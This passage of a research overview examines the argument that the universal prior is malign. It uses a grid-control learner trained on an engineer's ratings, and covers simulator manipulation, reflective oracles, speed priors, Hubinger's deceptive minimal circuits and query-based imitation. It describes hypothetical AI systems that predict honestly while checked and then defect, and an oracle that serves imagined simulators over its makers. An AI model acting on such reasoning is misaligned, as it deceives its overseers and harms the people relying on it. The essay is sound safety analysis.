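The "muman", which answers every question as the engineer would but has Mu's values, is such a case. If that hypothesis is shorter than the intended model, the learner can forecast every rating correctly and still serve Mu. Convergence theorems for universal priors show that the learner's forecasts approach the true probabilities, but not that its belief concentrates on the true program. They therefore don't guarantee that a learner that acts on the values inside a hypothesis will act on the right values.

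More varied feedback does help against accidental errors about values. If one hypothesis is that the engineer cares about hospitals and another is that she cares about avoiding complaints, the designers can propose a change that keeps a hospital supplied but annoys 10,000 customers. The two hypotheses predict different ratings for this change, so the engineer's answer counts against one of them, but no question of this kind can expose the muman.

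Wentworth's condition is also much harder to meet here. The learner needs the engineer's values mainly for proposals that the engineer can't judge. The engineer's ratings of those proposals don't show which decision is correct, however many the learner collects.

### Predictors that influence their own data

Wentworth's cases in which the guarantee fails still need an answer, since a learner that helps run a grid affects what happens there. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the general difficulty. Traditional theories place an agent outside its environment, but a real agent has to use models that fit inside the world they describe and reason about itself as part of that world.

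In Wentworth's most extreme case, the world contains a copy of the predictor. The copy makes the same forecast as the original, and the world is set up so that something else happens. An engineer who saw every forecast and always did the opposite would have the same effect. The learner would get every rating wrong, while guessing by coin toss would get about half of them right. No finite K limits the number of mistakes, because no program in the ordinary universal prior generates these ratings.

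Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, repair this failure for a class of idealised predictors. They want each agent's hypotheses to satisfy a condition called a grain of truth, which means that they include the true world even when it contains other agents who are modelling that agent in turn. Adding the missing hypotheses one at a time doesn't work, because each addition can leave another agent's hypotheses incomplete. If agent A's hypotheses grow to include agent B's behaviour, A's best plan may change, and B's hypotheses may then no longer include A. Adding A's new plan to B's hypotheses may change B's behaviour in the same way. The set of hypotheses therefore has to contain the agents who reason with it from the start.

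They construct one by giving every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program can query the oracle about whether the predictor currently assigns more than a certain probability to the next bit being 1. The predictor is a weighted mixture of all these programs, so its behaviour depends on the oracle's answers about it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. They call the resulting predictor a reflective universal inductor, and prove that its forecasts converge to the truth in every world that one of these programs generates.

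The oracle avoids a contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this for a related type of oracle. In their example, a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine will print a 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be right, so the oracle has to toss a fair coin, and the machine prints a 1 exactly half the time. The contrarian engineer becomes predictable in the same sense. The engineer consults the oracle to find out what to contradict and so approves half the proposals at random, and the learner comes to forecast 50 per cent.

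This restores the guarantee in the settings where Wentworth identified the problem, but it doesn't remove the malign hypotheses. The new set of hypotheses includes every computable universe, including every universe of reasoners in the old set. The total loss is again at most the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's weight, and this limit still doesn't determine when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do. Christiano had already told Wentworth, when discussing an earlier type of reflective oracle, that replacing the universal prior in this way seemed to leave "an identical problem".

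Access to the oracle might even make the reasoners' work easier. One objection to Christiano's argument was that they would have to simulate a learner that is simulating them, and would get the result too late to use it. If the laws of their universe gave them this access, they could ask the oracle what the learner was about to forecast without simulating the learner.

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee good decisions in this setting either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to settle on the best response to its own beliefs, even when its hypotheses include the truth. Their counterexample uses a specially chosen reference machine, so it doesn't show that such failures are common.

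The restored guarantee is weakest for self-fulfilling forecasts. If the engineer gives whatever feedback the learner predicts, forecasts of approval and rejection are equally accurate. Meulemans and colleagues say it is unclear whether a given prior determines a unique reflective inductor, and a theorem that guarantees accuracy gives no basis for choosing between two accurate forecasts. Which forecast the learner makes therefore depends on which hypotheses have the most weight.

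## Whether a learner would be wrong to believe it is simulated

If malign hypotheses have most of the weight, the grid learner in effect believes that its data come from a simulation and that the simulators will decide the engineer's next rating. Xu blames such beliefs partly on the prior's unintuitive notion of simplicity. But the belief might be a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, and even then it wouldn't settle what the learner should do. A householder who is almost sure there will be no fire still buys insurance, because the decision matters most if a fire happens.

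### An oracle without a universal prior

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the problem does not depend on the universal prior. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the most likely observable result of a decision. When neighbouring aliens demand territory, people ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in. The demands are unjust and, by any normal calculation, humans would win the war, so fighting has the better prospects.

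The oracle then reasons that simulating only an oracle and its observations takes little compute, so for every real decision of this importance there could be millions of simulated ones. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators' likely purpose is to influence real oracles that reason the same way. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a President who disapproves after a war and approves after a surrender, so it forecasts that surrender will win approval.

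This reasoning does not depend on program length. The oracle only has to believe that simulators have a motive to run it, and guess roughly what they want.

Some commenters doubted that an AI could guess what its simulators want, since almost any goal might lead somebody to run a simulation. They said the simulators might even be humans who had won the war and were trying to counteract the aliens' influence. Matolcsi replied that all possible simulators would benefit if people handed power to an AI whose job was to estimate the simulators' values and serve them. That is a good answer when the decision is about handing over power, but it gives the grid learner little help in guessing whether simulators want new control software.

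Matolcsi uses the universal prior because an infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated oracles and infinitely many real ones, and comparing their numbers is meaningless without some way of weighting them. The universal prior weights each moment by how few bits it takes to specify a universe and find the moment in it. Simulators can then gain influence by running one simulation in a place that is easy to describe, instead of running millions.

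Matolcsi concludes that it hardly matters whether life can arise in very simple universes or control simple channels, because simulators in a universe like ours could run more simulations instead. This argument works for reasoners that count copies, but it goes too far for a learner that uses the exact prior. A program still has to single out one copy, so extra copies do little to make up for the lack of a short description.

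### The Holy One and the milkmaid

Kosoy also argued, in her review of Xu's essay, that the problem extends beyond the universal prior. In her story, a highly intelligent being wakes inside a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards have summoned it to repair a weakness in the fabric of their cosmos, and their spell makes it want to help whoever summoned it. The repair is easy, but the being wonders why it is the "Holy One" and not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea.

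To answer this, the being develops a theory of which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations do. It finds that many of them would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. The simulation hypothesis explains the world's laws no better than ordinary physics does, but it explains very well why the being is the Holy One. The being decides that the simulators are its true summoners and prepares to give them what they want.

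Kosoy identified three conditions for this outcome: a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the agent's own observations and actions, and enough reasoning power to work out what other civilisations would do. She argued that any powerful agent needs the first, and that designers can't safely assume the third is absent, since a more capable system might acquire it. That leaves the second as the condition to remove, and it is the one that gives malign hypotheses their advantage in bridge rules.

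The same reasoning is much less convincing for a milkmaid, because simulators have little reason to target her. Two inhabitants of the same world can therefore agree about its physics but disagree about whether they are simulated. Matolcsi makes a similar point in a story where the oracle's advice has delivered a farmer's planet to the aliens. The farmer asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence oracles. The oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if the farmer existed.

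So the grid learner might be justified in believing it is simulated while the engineer is justified in believing it isn't. Even if the learner has made no error, the engineer shouldn't want it to act on its belief.

A commenter on Kosoy's story found the Holy One's reasoning strange by human standards, because people care about concrete things as well as abstract ones. A person in the Holy One's place would come to care about the wizard standing there as well as about "my summoner", and might stop and ask if the two no longer seemed to be the same person. The commenter was confident that no theory about other universes could justify stabbing a family member. Kosoy replied that people already cut one another open in surgery because they believe it helps, and that someone might stab a relative if convinced that doing so would send the whole family to heaven and that refusing would send them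 to hell.

The commenter also couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any such theory. Kosoy said this was because nobody has the theory yet. Such a theory might, for example, explain the exact, otherwise unexplained value of a constant of nature as the value that simulators like to use. An AI with that evidence would be right to reason about simulators.

This argument supports the belief only for an agent that has such evidence, and the story assumes that the Holy One finds it. The commenter also argued that if Kosoy herself would reject the simulators' case after thinking it over, a smart AI should reject it too. As the milkmaid example shows, that doesn't follow, because Kosoy and the AI are in different positions and the simulators may have a motive to simulate only one of them.

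### A prior that leaves out its own computer

Cole Wyeth used to think that a high credence in being simulated would not be a mistake. He argued that if the universal prior is a sound way to reason and gives substantial weight to interfering simulators, people should take them seriously too, and there is no attack to defend against. He partly abandoned this view in 2025 after conversations with Kosoy and other researchers, and explains why in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

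Anything that makes inferences about our universe is presumably part of it, but the universal prior gives no extra weight to worlds in which something is computing the predictions. It therefore assigns a low probability to the data coming from a decision-maker's sensor. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers gains an advantage because it makes this more probable.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for God addressed to someone who thinks the mind is separate from the physical world. The argument is that it seems unlikely that you would be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, and you had better find out what He wants. Wyeth had expected the prior's preference for simplicity to defeat such arguments, but now thinks universal induction gives them more credence than people might, because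 it inappropriately treats being inside a robot as improbable.

This is an error in a straightforward sense. The grid learner's designers know that it runs on a computer and that people built it to forecast ratings. If the learner could take these facts for granted, the simulators would gain nothing by explaining them. But Matolcsi's oracle accepts that it is an oracle and still concludes that it is simulated. Correcting the prior's error should therefore lower the learner's credence that it is simulated, but other arguments could keep it high.

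Wyeth also doubts that simulators could exploit the defect. Besides meeting all the demands on their own universe, they need the learner's universe to be computable and preferably simple, since they would have to run far more simulations to include a complex one. The learner must also be able to reason about the simulators, and this reasoning would presumably be difficult and approximate.

If the learner suspects that the simulators will intervene after some pivotal decision, each such decision that passes without intervention is also evidence against the suspicion. Wyeth assumes that pivotal moments have short descriptions, so they make up a smaller share of the record as it grows. For example, only 1,023 strings are shorter than 10 bits, so at most 1,023 proposals can have descriptions that short. That is about 1 per cent of the first 100,000 proposals and 0.1 per cent of the first million.

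The learner should therefore eventually learn that nobody is intervening. But this could take many years, and the possibility of intervention by simulators could still affect important decisions in the meantime, including the one about the new control software. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", though he finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument.

### How unusual the learner is

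When Charlie Steiner began some rough calculations in 2022, his intuition was that the prior was not especially malign. He suspected that there were far fewer simple worlds whose inhabitants could interfere than complicated worlds those inhabitants would want to influence. The calculations changed his mind about the exact prior, but not about its practical importance.

A person who lives for 80 years and receives 10 million bits a second accumulates about 10^16 bits of experience. The Earth has around 10^51 electrons, so a program that listed their states would be far longer than the experience it was meant to explain. A program that simulates the whole universe from its laws is much shorter, and Steiner thought describing the universe might take only a few hundred bits. But the program must also single out one observer among all the similar ones, whereas simulators only have to single out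 one among those who use a universal prior.

The simulators save more bits when fewer observers use the prior. If m out of n similar observers use it, the saving is about log₂(n/m) bits. Among a trillion similar computers, that is 40 bits if only one uses the prior and 10 bits if a billion do. If they all do, the simulators save nothing and still have to specify their own universe. A learner that uses the prior for routine work in a world where everyone does the same would then have little reason to think it was simulated. Steiner made an exception for unusual users, such as the first person in a universe to base a crucial decision on the prior, because they are easy to single out however many others follow.

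Steiner also proposed a solution to nostalgebraist's timing problem, in which the simulators must simulate a prior that contains them. They can run the user's universe until just before anyone first consults the prior, then output the user's data followed by the continuation they want. If they control the prior's answer, they know it in advance and can continue the simulation to the next consultation. If they don't control it, they can simulate what follows each possible answer. This adds one bit to their program's length for every bit of the answer, but ordinary programs grow by the same amount because they can't predict the answer either.

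Despite this, Steiner regarded the problem as mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a device that can consult the exact prior. A learner could try to reason about the simulators without running them, but it couldn't work out from their general aims which bit they would print. He allowed for easy cases. If a bomb would destroy the universe when the next bit was a 1, most simulators would probably print a 0. It is much harder to trace the distant consequences of new control software for a regional grid, or to work out what the simulators would prefer.

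### Acting as if unsimulated

Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake in the oracle story was asking for probabilities. People needed each outcome's probability weighted by how much depended on it.

Consider a version of the grid learner with a fixed goal, to keep as many homes supplied as possible. It is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a small simulation, where installing the software would earn a reward worth as much to it as supplying ten homes. If it is not simulated, installing the software would black out a million homes. The expected loss from installing it is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 homes, and the expected gain is about 10. The learner should refuse, even though it thinks the reward is far more likely than the blackout. In general, the unsimulated case should decide the matter if

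P(unsimulated) × stakes if unsimulated > P(simulated) × stakes if simulated.

Matolcsi applies this to himself. While writing, he thought he was probably in a short simulation of somebody thinking about simulations, and that there was a decent chance he would see a final message of thanks in the sky. Yet he would refuse to bet $100 that the message would appear, because the money would be worthless if he won.

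The calculation for the grid depends on the size of the malign hypotheses' lead. The stakes differ by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 bits. If the learner assigned a one-in-a-million probability to being unsimulated, the expected loss would fall to one home and it would install the software. As a commenter on Matolcsi's essay pointed out, anyone who calculates expected impact still needs a prior over worlds.

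Christiano suggested a more robust version in his discussion with Kosoy. The agent would judge its choices by how they affect what it values, and use induction only to learn what those effects are. Something like a universal prior would still determine how much each universe matters, but the agent's data stream would have no special status. Malign hypotheses could then dominate the agent's beliefs about what it will experience without dominating what it cares about. For the grid learner, an easy-to-find channel would no longer make the simulators' universe matter more.

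Simulators could respond by promising an enormous reward in their own universe, which would raise the stakes in the simulated case. Matolcsi considers this a fair deal that an agent should be willing to weigh, unlike the trick played on the oracle. A commenter on Wyeth's essay worried that an agent whose prior overrated the simulators' universe would give up far too much in return. Wyeth answered that the agent would learn from broken promises, but the commenter replied that by then it might have done something irreversible, such as handing over all its power. Wyeth noted that threats could remain credible even longer, because an agent that always complies never finds out whether the simulators would have carried them out.

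An agent might do better to adopt a policy of ignoring simulators. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that simulators run an agent only if they expect to influence it, so they have no reason to run one that won't respond. A critic objected that malign hypotheses don't look malign to the agent that has them. The agent's model of the world starts to predict that most of the available actions will end terribly, and the agent has to rely on some model to choose an action. The policy seems workable for an agent that reasons explicitly about simulators, but it gives little protection to one that receives only a forecast.

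### When the goal has to be learned

A learner used purely for prediction does not weigh how much is at stake in each world. If it assigns 99.9 per cent probability to simulations in which the next rating is an approval, it forecasts an approval, because a correct forecast inside a simulation counts as much as one outside. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay proposed designing the oracle to aim only at giving accurate answers to its makers in the unsimulated world, so that its accuracy in simulations would not count. This is the right aim for the grid learner too, but it again requires a formal definition of which programs involve a simulation.

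The difficulty is deeper when the learner infers its goal from the engineer's ratings. The calculation about blackouts worked because the learner measured both cases in homes supplied, but here the cases have no common unit. If the intended model is true, blacking out a million homes is a disaster. If the demonstrator is really a muman with Mu's values, the blackout may not matter at all, and something else the learner can affect may matter enormously.

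The designers could put the two sets of values on one scale by treating the best and worst outcomes under each hypothesis as equally far apart. The stakes would then be equal, so the learner would act on the hypothesis with 99.9 per cent probability and serve Mu. The designers could instead give more weight to hypotheses in which the learner controls more physical resources. That would count against small simulations, but it would favour any hypothesis in which Mu offered the learner a share of a vast universe. The designers would also have to assume how value grows with resources before the learner had inferred anything about what the engineer values.

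Real and simulated copies of the AI receive identical ratings and make the same inference from them. If that inference favours the muman, the real copy adopts Mu's values even though Mu has never touched its data. Acting as if it were unsimulated would then only make it pursue those values in the real world. This undermines one participant's suggestion, in the discussion that introduced Mu, that real copies could ignore Mu and recover the right values from real humans because Mu could tamper only with the copies it was running.

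## Whether the argument applies to predictors that can be built

Nobody can compute the exact universal prior, so a grid learner that engineers could build would have to use a method that needs less computation. It might stop each program after a fixed time, or it might be a neural network that never lists any programs. Either change could exclude the simulated reasoners, but it could also exclude the intended model.

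### Reasoners on a limited budget

Beings who live inside a computable program cannot compute the uncomputable prior they hope to influence, as nostalgebraist objected in 2024. If the predictor instead has limited computing power, the difficulty is that it runs the beings' program itself, so they must use less computation than it does and still work out what it will do.

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a limited learner that gives equal weight to all programs of N bits and stops each one after T steps. Short programs still get the most weight, because a program of K bits can be followed by any filler and so takes up about 2^(−K) of the list. The learner's total error still exceeds that of any predictor short and fast enough to be on the list by at most about that predictor's length in bits. Running the whole list takes 2^N × T steps. If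 N is 100, each program gets less than 10^(−30) of that computation, so reasoners inside one program can't rerun the learner.

One reply to nostalgebraist is that the reasoners may not have to run the learner in full, because a faster algorithm for the same task often exists. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes 999,999 additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer in three operations. A learner that tries every 100-bit program is extremely wasteful, since nearly all of them print junk, so the reasoners could probably anticipate its forecasts with much less computation. They would also need only a partial understanding of the learner to influence it. If they knew which few hypotheses still fitted the engineer's ratings, and what those hypotheses implied about the control software, they would know most of what they needed.

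A practical learner would even make part of the reasoners' work easier. It would normally let a hypothesis read the earlier ratings before predicting the next one, so the reasoners would receive the record of the engineer's flu and the blackout without having to simulate either.

The objection is still strong against hypotheses that literally run a universe. But the time limit also excludes the intended model. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that such a limit will usually exclude our own universe, which is "insanely compute inefficient". The learner might instead find a more efficient method of induction that has its own prior and possibly its own goals.

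The first commenter was content with that, arguing that most science outside particle physics consists of approximations that take little computation, and that a program in which one general predictor runs another would hardly ever be the shortest program for the second. The critic answered that a description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than one of a predictor that learns about it, and offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how limits on error could exclude predictors with goals. The commenter pointed to the limit on total error, but this doesn't answer the critic because the limit still allows one well-timed false forecast.

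### Charging for running time

Instead of stopping programs at a deadline, a learner can charge them for every doubling of their running time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior of this kind in 2002. In the simple form that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes, a program's weight is

2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p), which amounts to a cost of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) bits,

where t(p) is the number of steps the program takes to print the data.

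Schmidhuber's own definition works in phases, each with half the weight of the one before. In phase i, every program of ℓ bits, up to a length of i, runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so a program that needs t steps first succeeds in phase ℓ + log₂ t. With the usual weight of 2^(−ℓ) for length, its total contribution is roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t, so length counts twice and time matters less by comparison. To make the computation finite, *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) fixes program length and limits running time to n² steps, with no guarantee that the results approach the full speed prior.

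The speed prior should penalize malign hypotheses because their programs simulate much of a universe's history before they output anything useful. Xu suggests that faster programs might therefore dominate, though a universe with very fast inhabitants could still dominate instead.

The penalty makes little difference, however. A simulation of 10^120 steps loses about 400 bits, but the intended model loses a similar number if it also simulates a universe from its beginning. If the reasoners' program takes a million times as many steps as the intended model, it loses only 20 more bits. Christiano's figures for cameras and high-energy events give the reasoners a 400-bit lead before the penalty, so they would keep nearly all of it.

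The speed prior helps a hypothesis more if it models the engineer directly and leaves out the rest of the universe. If that takes 10^15 steps, the hypothesis gains about 350 bits relative to the simulation of 10^120 steps. But 350 bits is about 44 characters of text, and a description of the engineer's habits, knowledge and moods would surely be much longer. The slow simulation therefore still gets more weight, unless a universe and its bridge rule take nearly as many bits to specify as the engineer does.

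A commenter on Xu's essay proposed a much harsher rule, weighting a program that runs for T steps by 2^(−T), and considered the problem solved. Each step halves a program's weight, so any program that simulates a universe would have too little weight to matter. The same is true of any program that learns much about the engineer. A program that merely stores the 100,000 ratings and prints them one per step is about 100,000 bits long and runs for about 100,000 steps, which gives it a weight of about 2^(−200,000). To outweigh it, a program that models the engineer must have a length in bits and a number of steps that add up to less than 200,000, which leaves fewer than two steps per rating. A useful time penalty would have to lie between these two rules, and its proper strength depends on how much computation an honest model of the engineer needs.

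### Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits

Even a perfectly chosen time penalty might not be enough. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the fastest program for a task can be unsafe. His argument concerns deceptive systems that can arise in training and does not depend on other universes. He examined the hope that deception takes extra time, because a deceptive program has to check whether it is still in training and an honest one does not. For this reason, Christiano had conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception.

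Hubinger represented the fastest program as a minimal circuit, the smallest arrangement of logic gates that reaches a required score. He made two assumptions:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B works by searching for a good policy for the task it faces and then running that policy.
2. On at least one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive policy.

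He then combined the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then follows that task's rules and rewards. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the original tasks, so the same circuits reach B and the smallest of them is unchanged. Whenever the draw picks the bad task, this circuit finds the deceptive policy and runs it, so the minimal circuit for the combined task is deceptive.

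A learner might serve 1,000 grids, each with its own engineer. Storing a separate model of each engineer might take more gates than one procedure that learns a model from an engineer's early ratings, in which case the smallest circuit would contain a learner. If the quickest way for this inner learner to find a model is to try short programs, nothing would make it favor fast ones, and its search might bring back the hypotheses that the designers excluded by demanding a small circuit. Hubinger called this difficulty "forwarding the guarantee". Designers would need a requirement that made the circuit apply the same requirement to whatever it searched for, and he left open whether one exists.

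A commenter noticed that the proof uses no fact about deception and would work equally well for any other property, so everything depends on its two assumptions. Another critic doubted the first assumption, arguing that if the demand for speed removes the extra thinking that deception involves, it should also remove the search and leave a circuit with the right answers built in. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every task added, while a learning procedure takes about the same time for each, so the procedure needs less computation when the set of tasks is large enough. For example, it is hard to beat repeatedly stepping downhill as a way to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The critic accepted that a table would do worse when the inputs are unlimited, but still expected a collection of good direct shortcuts to beat a circuit that had to learn.

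The proof is correct, but it shows only that a circuit can't be trusted merely because it is small. Nobody has shown a real task that meets both assumptions. A fast computation can also need a large circuit, since looking up an answer in a huge table may take few steps while storing the table takes an enormous number of gates. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* therefore treats a program's length, its running time and the size of the equivalent circuit as separate measures, and disputes both Hubinger's proof and his doubts about the speed prior.

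In this dispute, Hubinger argues that varied tasks favour programs that learn. According to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a sharp penalty on running time might "squeeze out" the thinking that deception needs, but if the tasks are varied enough and the models large enough, short programs and fast programs will both tend to be ones that learn.

The same essay discusses a problem closer to interpretation use, in which designers want one part of a system to report information held in the rest of it. One candidate translates that information directly, and another predicts what a human would say. Direct translation may take unlimited computation, so a time penalty could easily favour the candidate that predicts the human. In the grid example, a program that works out whether the new software would keep the hospitals supplied could lose to one that guesses the engineer's opinion.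 A muman hypothesis needn't run any slower than the intended model, so a time penalty gives no reason to prefer the engineer's real values.

### From programs to neural networks

In 2020 Christiano extended his argument to neural networks. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the same training data, and the details of the training decide which one the designers get. Christiano treats these tendencies as a prior that nobody chose and that is far from what a thoughtful person would believe. Such a prior can still be universal in a broad sense. A prior P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that

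P(x) > c × Q(x) for every string x.

P will predict nearly as well as a better prior Q if it has enough data. When data is limited, the best explanation available to P may be a program that contains Q and uses Q to make its predictions.

Christiano expects that program to be an agent. An agent with time to think can improve on a random choice of programs before it sees any data. For instance, it can discard every hypothesis that doesn't explain why the agent exists or under which the agent's choices make no difference. As with simulated universes, the explanation that goes through the agent gets more weight than a direct one if this improvement saves more bits than it takes to specify the agent.

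The danger is again that the agent predicts well only while people can check its forecasts. A goal that leads to this behaviour might be easier to specify than the goal of predicting well for its own sake. Christiano was unsure how serious this would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance that it would matter. His preferred remedy was to give the system a better prior, learned from human judgement.

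One critic of such comparisons replied that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a single circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time. The critic argued that conclusions about short or fast programs don't apply to it, because it doesn't search over programs or circuits of different lengths. This is a fair objection to applying the numbers to neural networks, because no one knows how many bits of "length" an agent takes up in a network, or whether bits are the right unit.

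The fixed running time also rules out most of the original story. A network with a trillion parameters that uses each of them once performs about two trillion arithmetic operations per pass. Even thousands of passes would be far too little computation to simulate a planet on which life evolves. The agent would have to be part of the network, with its goals and ability to plan encoded in the parameters. But it wouldn't need an output channel or a simulation of the grid, because it would receive the ratings through the network's input and give its answer through the network's output.

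Christiano's argument about better priors still applies after these changes, since it doesn't involve another universe. But it needs evidence that networks find agents of this kind, and no such evidence exists. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether a trained model's predictions come from simulated reasoners who want to influence its users. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index edited by abramdemski and last updated in February 2026, lists ten essays, all theoretical. Hubinger came to doubt that a preference for small circuits would eliminate deception, and turned to experiments on trained models as the more promising way to settle the question. Experiments on deception in general could show whether networks ever hide goals, but not that those goals came from anything like the universes in Christiano's original argument.

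### Being weaker than one's own hypotheses

Christiano later became less worried about the universal prior itself. In his exchange with Wentworth about feedback, he agreed that malign hypotheses in the universal prior probably won't matter much in realistic cases. They are dangerous when a predictor is far weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, and he thought designers would want to avoid that situation for other reasons.

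His explanation was that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its resources very inefficiently, because it could have spent the same computing power on being smart itself. Deleting the malign hypotheses wouldn't help, since the predictor would then be even less capable and would lose out to systems that kept them. A well-designed grid learner would model the engineer at least as well as any agent it had the computing power to run, so such an agent would add little to its predictions.

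Kosoy replied that the predictor can reason about the attackers without using computing power to simulate them, as the Holy One does in her story. The commenter who imagined Mu had similarly argued that any realistic AI has to predict an environment much more complex than itself, so it must reason about things it can't emulate, including possible simulators. That commenter expected the problem to arise in most realistic designs.

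A chess amateur can be confident that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict any of the moves. This example partly supports Kosoy, but Steiner's doubt about forecasting a single bit still applies, because predicting whether the simulators would print an approval or a rejection is more like predicting a particular move than predicting the winner.

Christiano accepted that the situation is better, and no longer completely pathological, when the predictor only reasons about the prior. He still thought it was a bad sign if a predictor learns about the world by working out what other agents have concluded when it could learn the same lessons directly. Kosoy has acknowledged that an agent inside a hypothesis must be computationally simpler than the learner that runs it, and therefore performs worse. They still disagree about whether a capable AI might find good evidence that simulators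 exist. If it did, reasoning about them would be an efficient way to predict, so Christiano's efficiency test wouldn't exclude it.

Christiano's condition, which would make a predictor safe from this attack, is also hard to check. Designers can measure how well a network predicts the engineer, but they have no way to compare the network with every agent that its parameters could encode.

### Imitating people who have never seized power

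Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people should imitate them well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans with such control would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. They also argue that anyone who predicts that this training will produce such a system needs to establish every step of the argument with great care.

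Their paper, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, answers six arguments of this kind. Their reply to one of them, Christiano's 2016 argument, relies on a comparison of program lengths. They note that Christiano thinks his argument could be correct, but is not likely to be, for the advanced systems people will end up building.

Cohen and Hutter also consider a neural network containing a part that imitates the engineer and an agent that decides whether to pass the imitation on. During training, the agent's only useful job is to say yes every time, and they remark that "a rock could do that". Training adjusts the parameters towards better predictions, so they argue that it should gradually replace the agent with a constant yes and use the agent's parameters for something more useful. They don't consider this argument conclusive, partly because the agent and the imitator might share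 parameters in some designs.

The other reply is that an agent inside the network would model its actions as affecting only the computation that produces a forecast, since every effect it has observed happened there and this is the simplest model. To plan an attack on the grid, it would need to model how each of its possible outputs would change the outside world. The network's knowledge of the world doesn't supply this, even if it includes the computer the network runs on, because a description of the world covers only what the agent actually does and planning requires comparing actions it never takes. Including effects on the outside world would make the agent's model more complex, and nothing it has observed supports the addition.

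This argument is reasonable for an agent that has learned only from its own successes in training. It is weaker when applied to Christiano's reasoners, who never expected to observe the effects of their broadcasts.

The general case is also weaker for the grid than for human extinction. No human has taken over the world, but engineers sometimes approve bad software. A false forecast of approval would look like an ordinary human mistake, so a system could make one without obviously being a poor imitation.

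A predictor of human approval could be part of an imitator or a competent long-term planner, depending on how hard the designers make the rest of the system search for plans with high predicted approval. A system that drafted only the proposals the engineer would have drafted would be close to the imitator that Cohen and Hutter defend. The grid learner could instead generate a million plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted approval. Its search would then cover plans that no engineer would have thought of, including plans for which the forecast is badly wrong. Cohen and Hutter consider competent long-term planners a serious danger and want regulators to restrict them while treating imitators more leniently.

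## Asking the human when leading hypotheses disagree

When a malign hypothesis defects by making a false forecast, the intended model makes a different one. If the learner still gives the intended model some weight, it can notice the disagreement and ask the engineer instead of acting on a prediction. Such a request is called a query.

Suppose the only programs that still fit the ratings are the 990-bit reasoners' program and the 1,000-bit intended model from the earlier example. A learner that averages their forecasts installs the control software, because the shorter program has about 1,000 times the weight. If the learner compares the forecasts instead, it sees that the reasoners' program predicts "approve" and the intended model predicts "reject", so it has a reason to wait.

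### Using the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, which may include every program, weighted by length. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the demonstrator's decisions as evidence, not its own.

At each decision, the imitator ranks the models by their current weight and picks a leading group. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. In the grid example, the intended model has about 0.1 per cent of the weight, so it belongs to the group if α is one in 10,000. If α is one in 100, the model is left out and the imitator installs the software without asking. A model can be left out even when it is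 tied with the others, because an α of one in 100 admits only 100 of 10,000 models with equal weight.

The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. Suppose one leading model gives approval a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, so that they give rejection 0.1 and 0.4. The imitator approves with probability 0.6, rejects with probability 0.1, and asks the engineer with the remaining probability of 0.3. If one model gives approval a probability of 1 and another gives rejection a probability of 1, both minimums are zero, so the imitator always asks.

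As long as the true model is in the leading group, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the engineer would be. Reasoners in a malign hypothesis can lower the probability of an action and so force a query, but they can't raise it.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, using about half a million possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations are too unlike the ones the client wants. At one point the leading models gave a certain recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the agent 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs. None of the simulation's models was deceptive, so it is a better test of how often the imitator has to ask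 than of how well asking protects against deceptive models.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees assume that one of the models, with prior weight w, matches the demonstrator exactly. The designers also have to set α well below w, and they can only estimate w.

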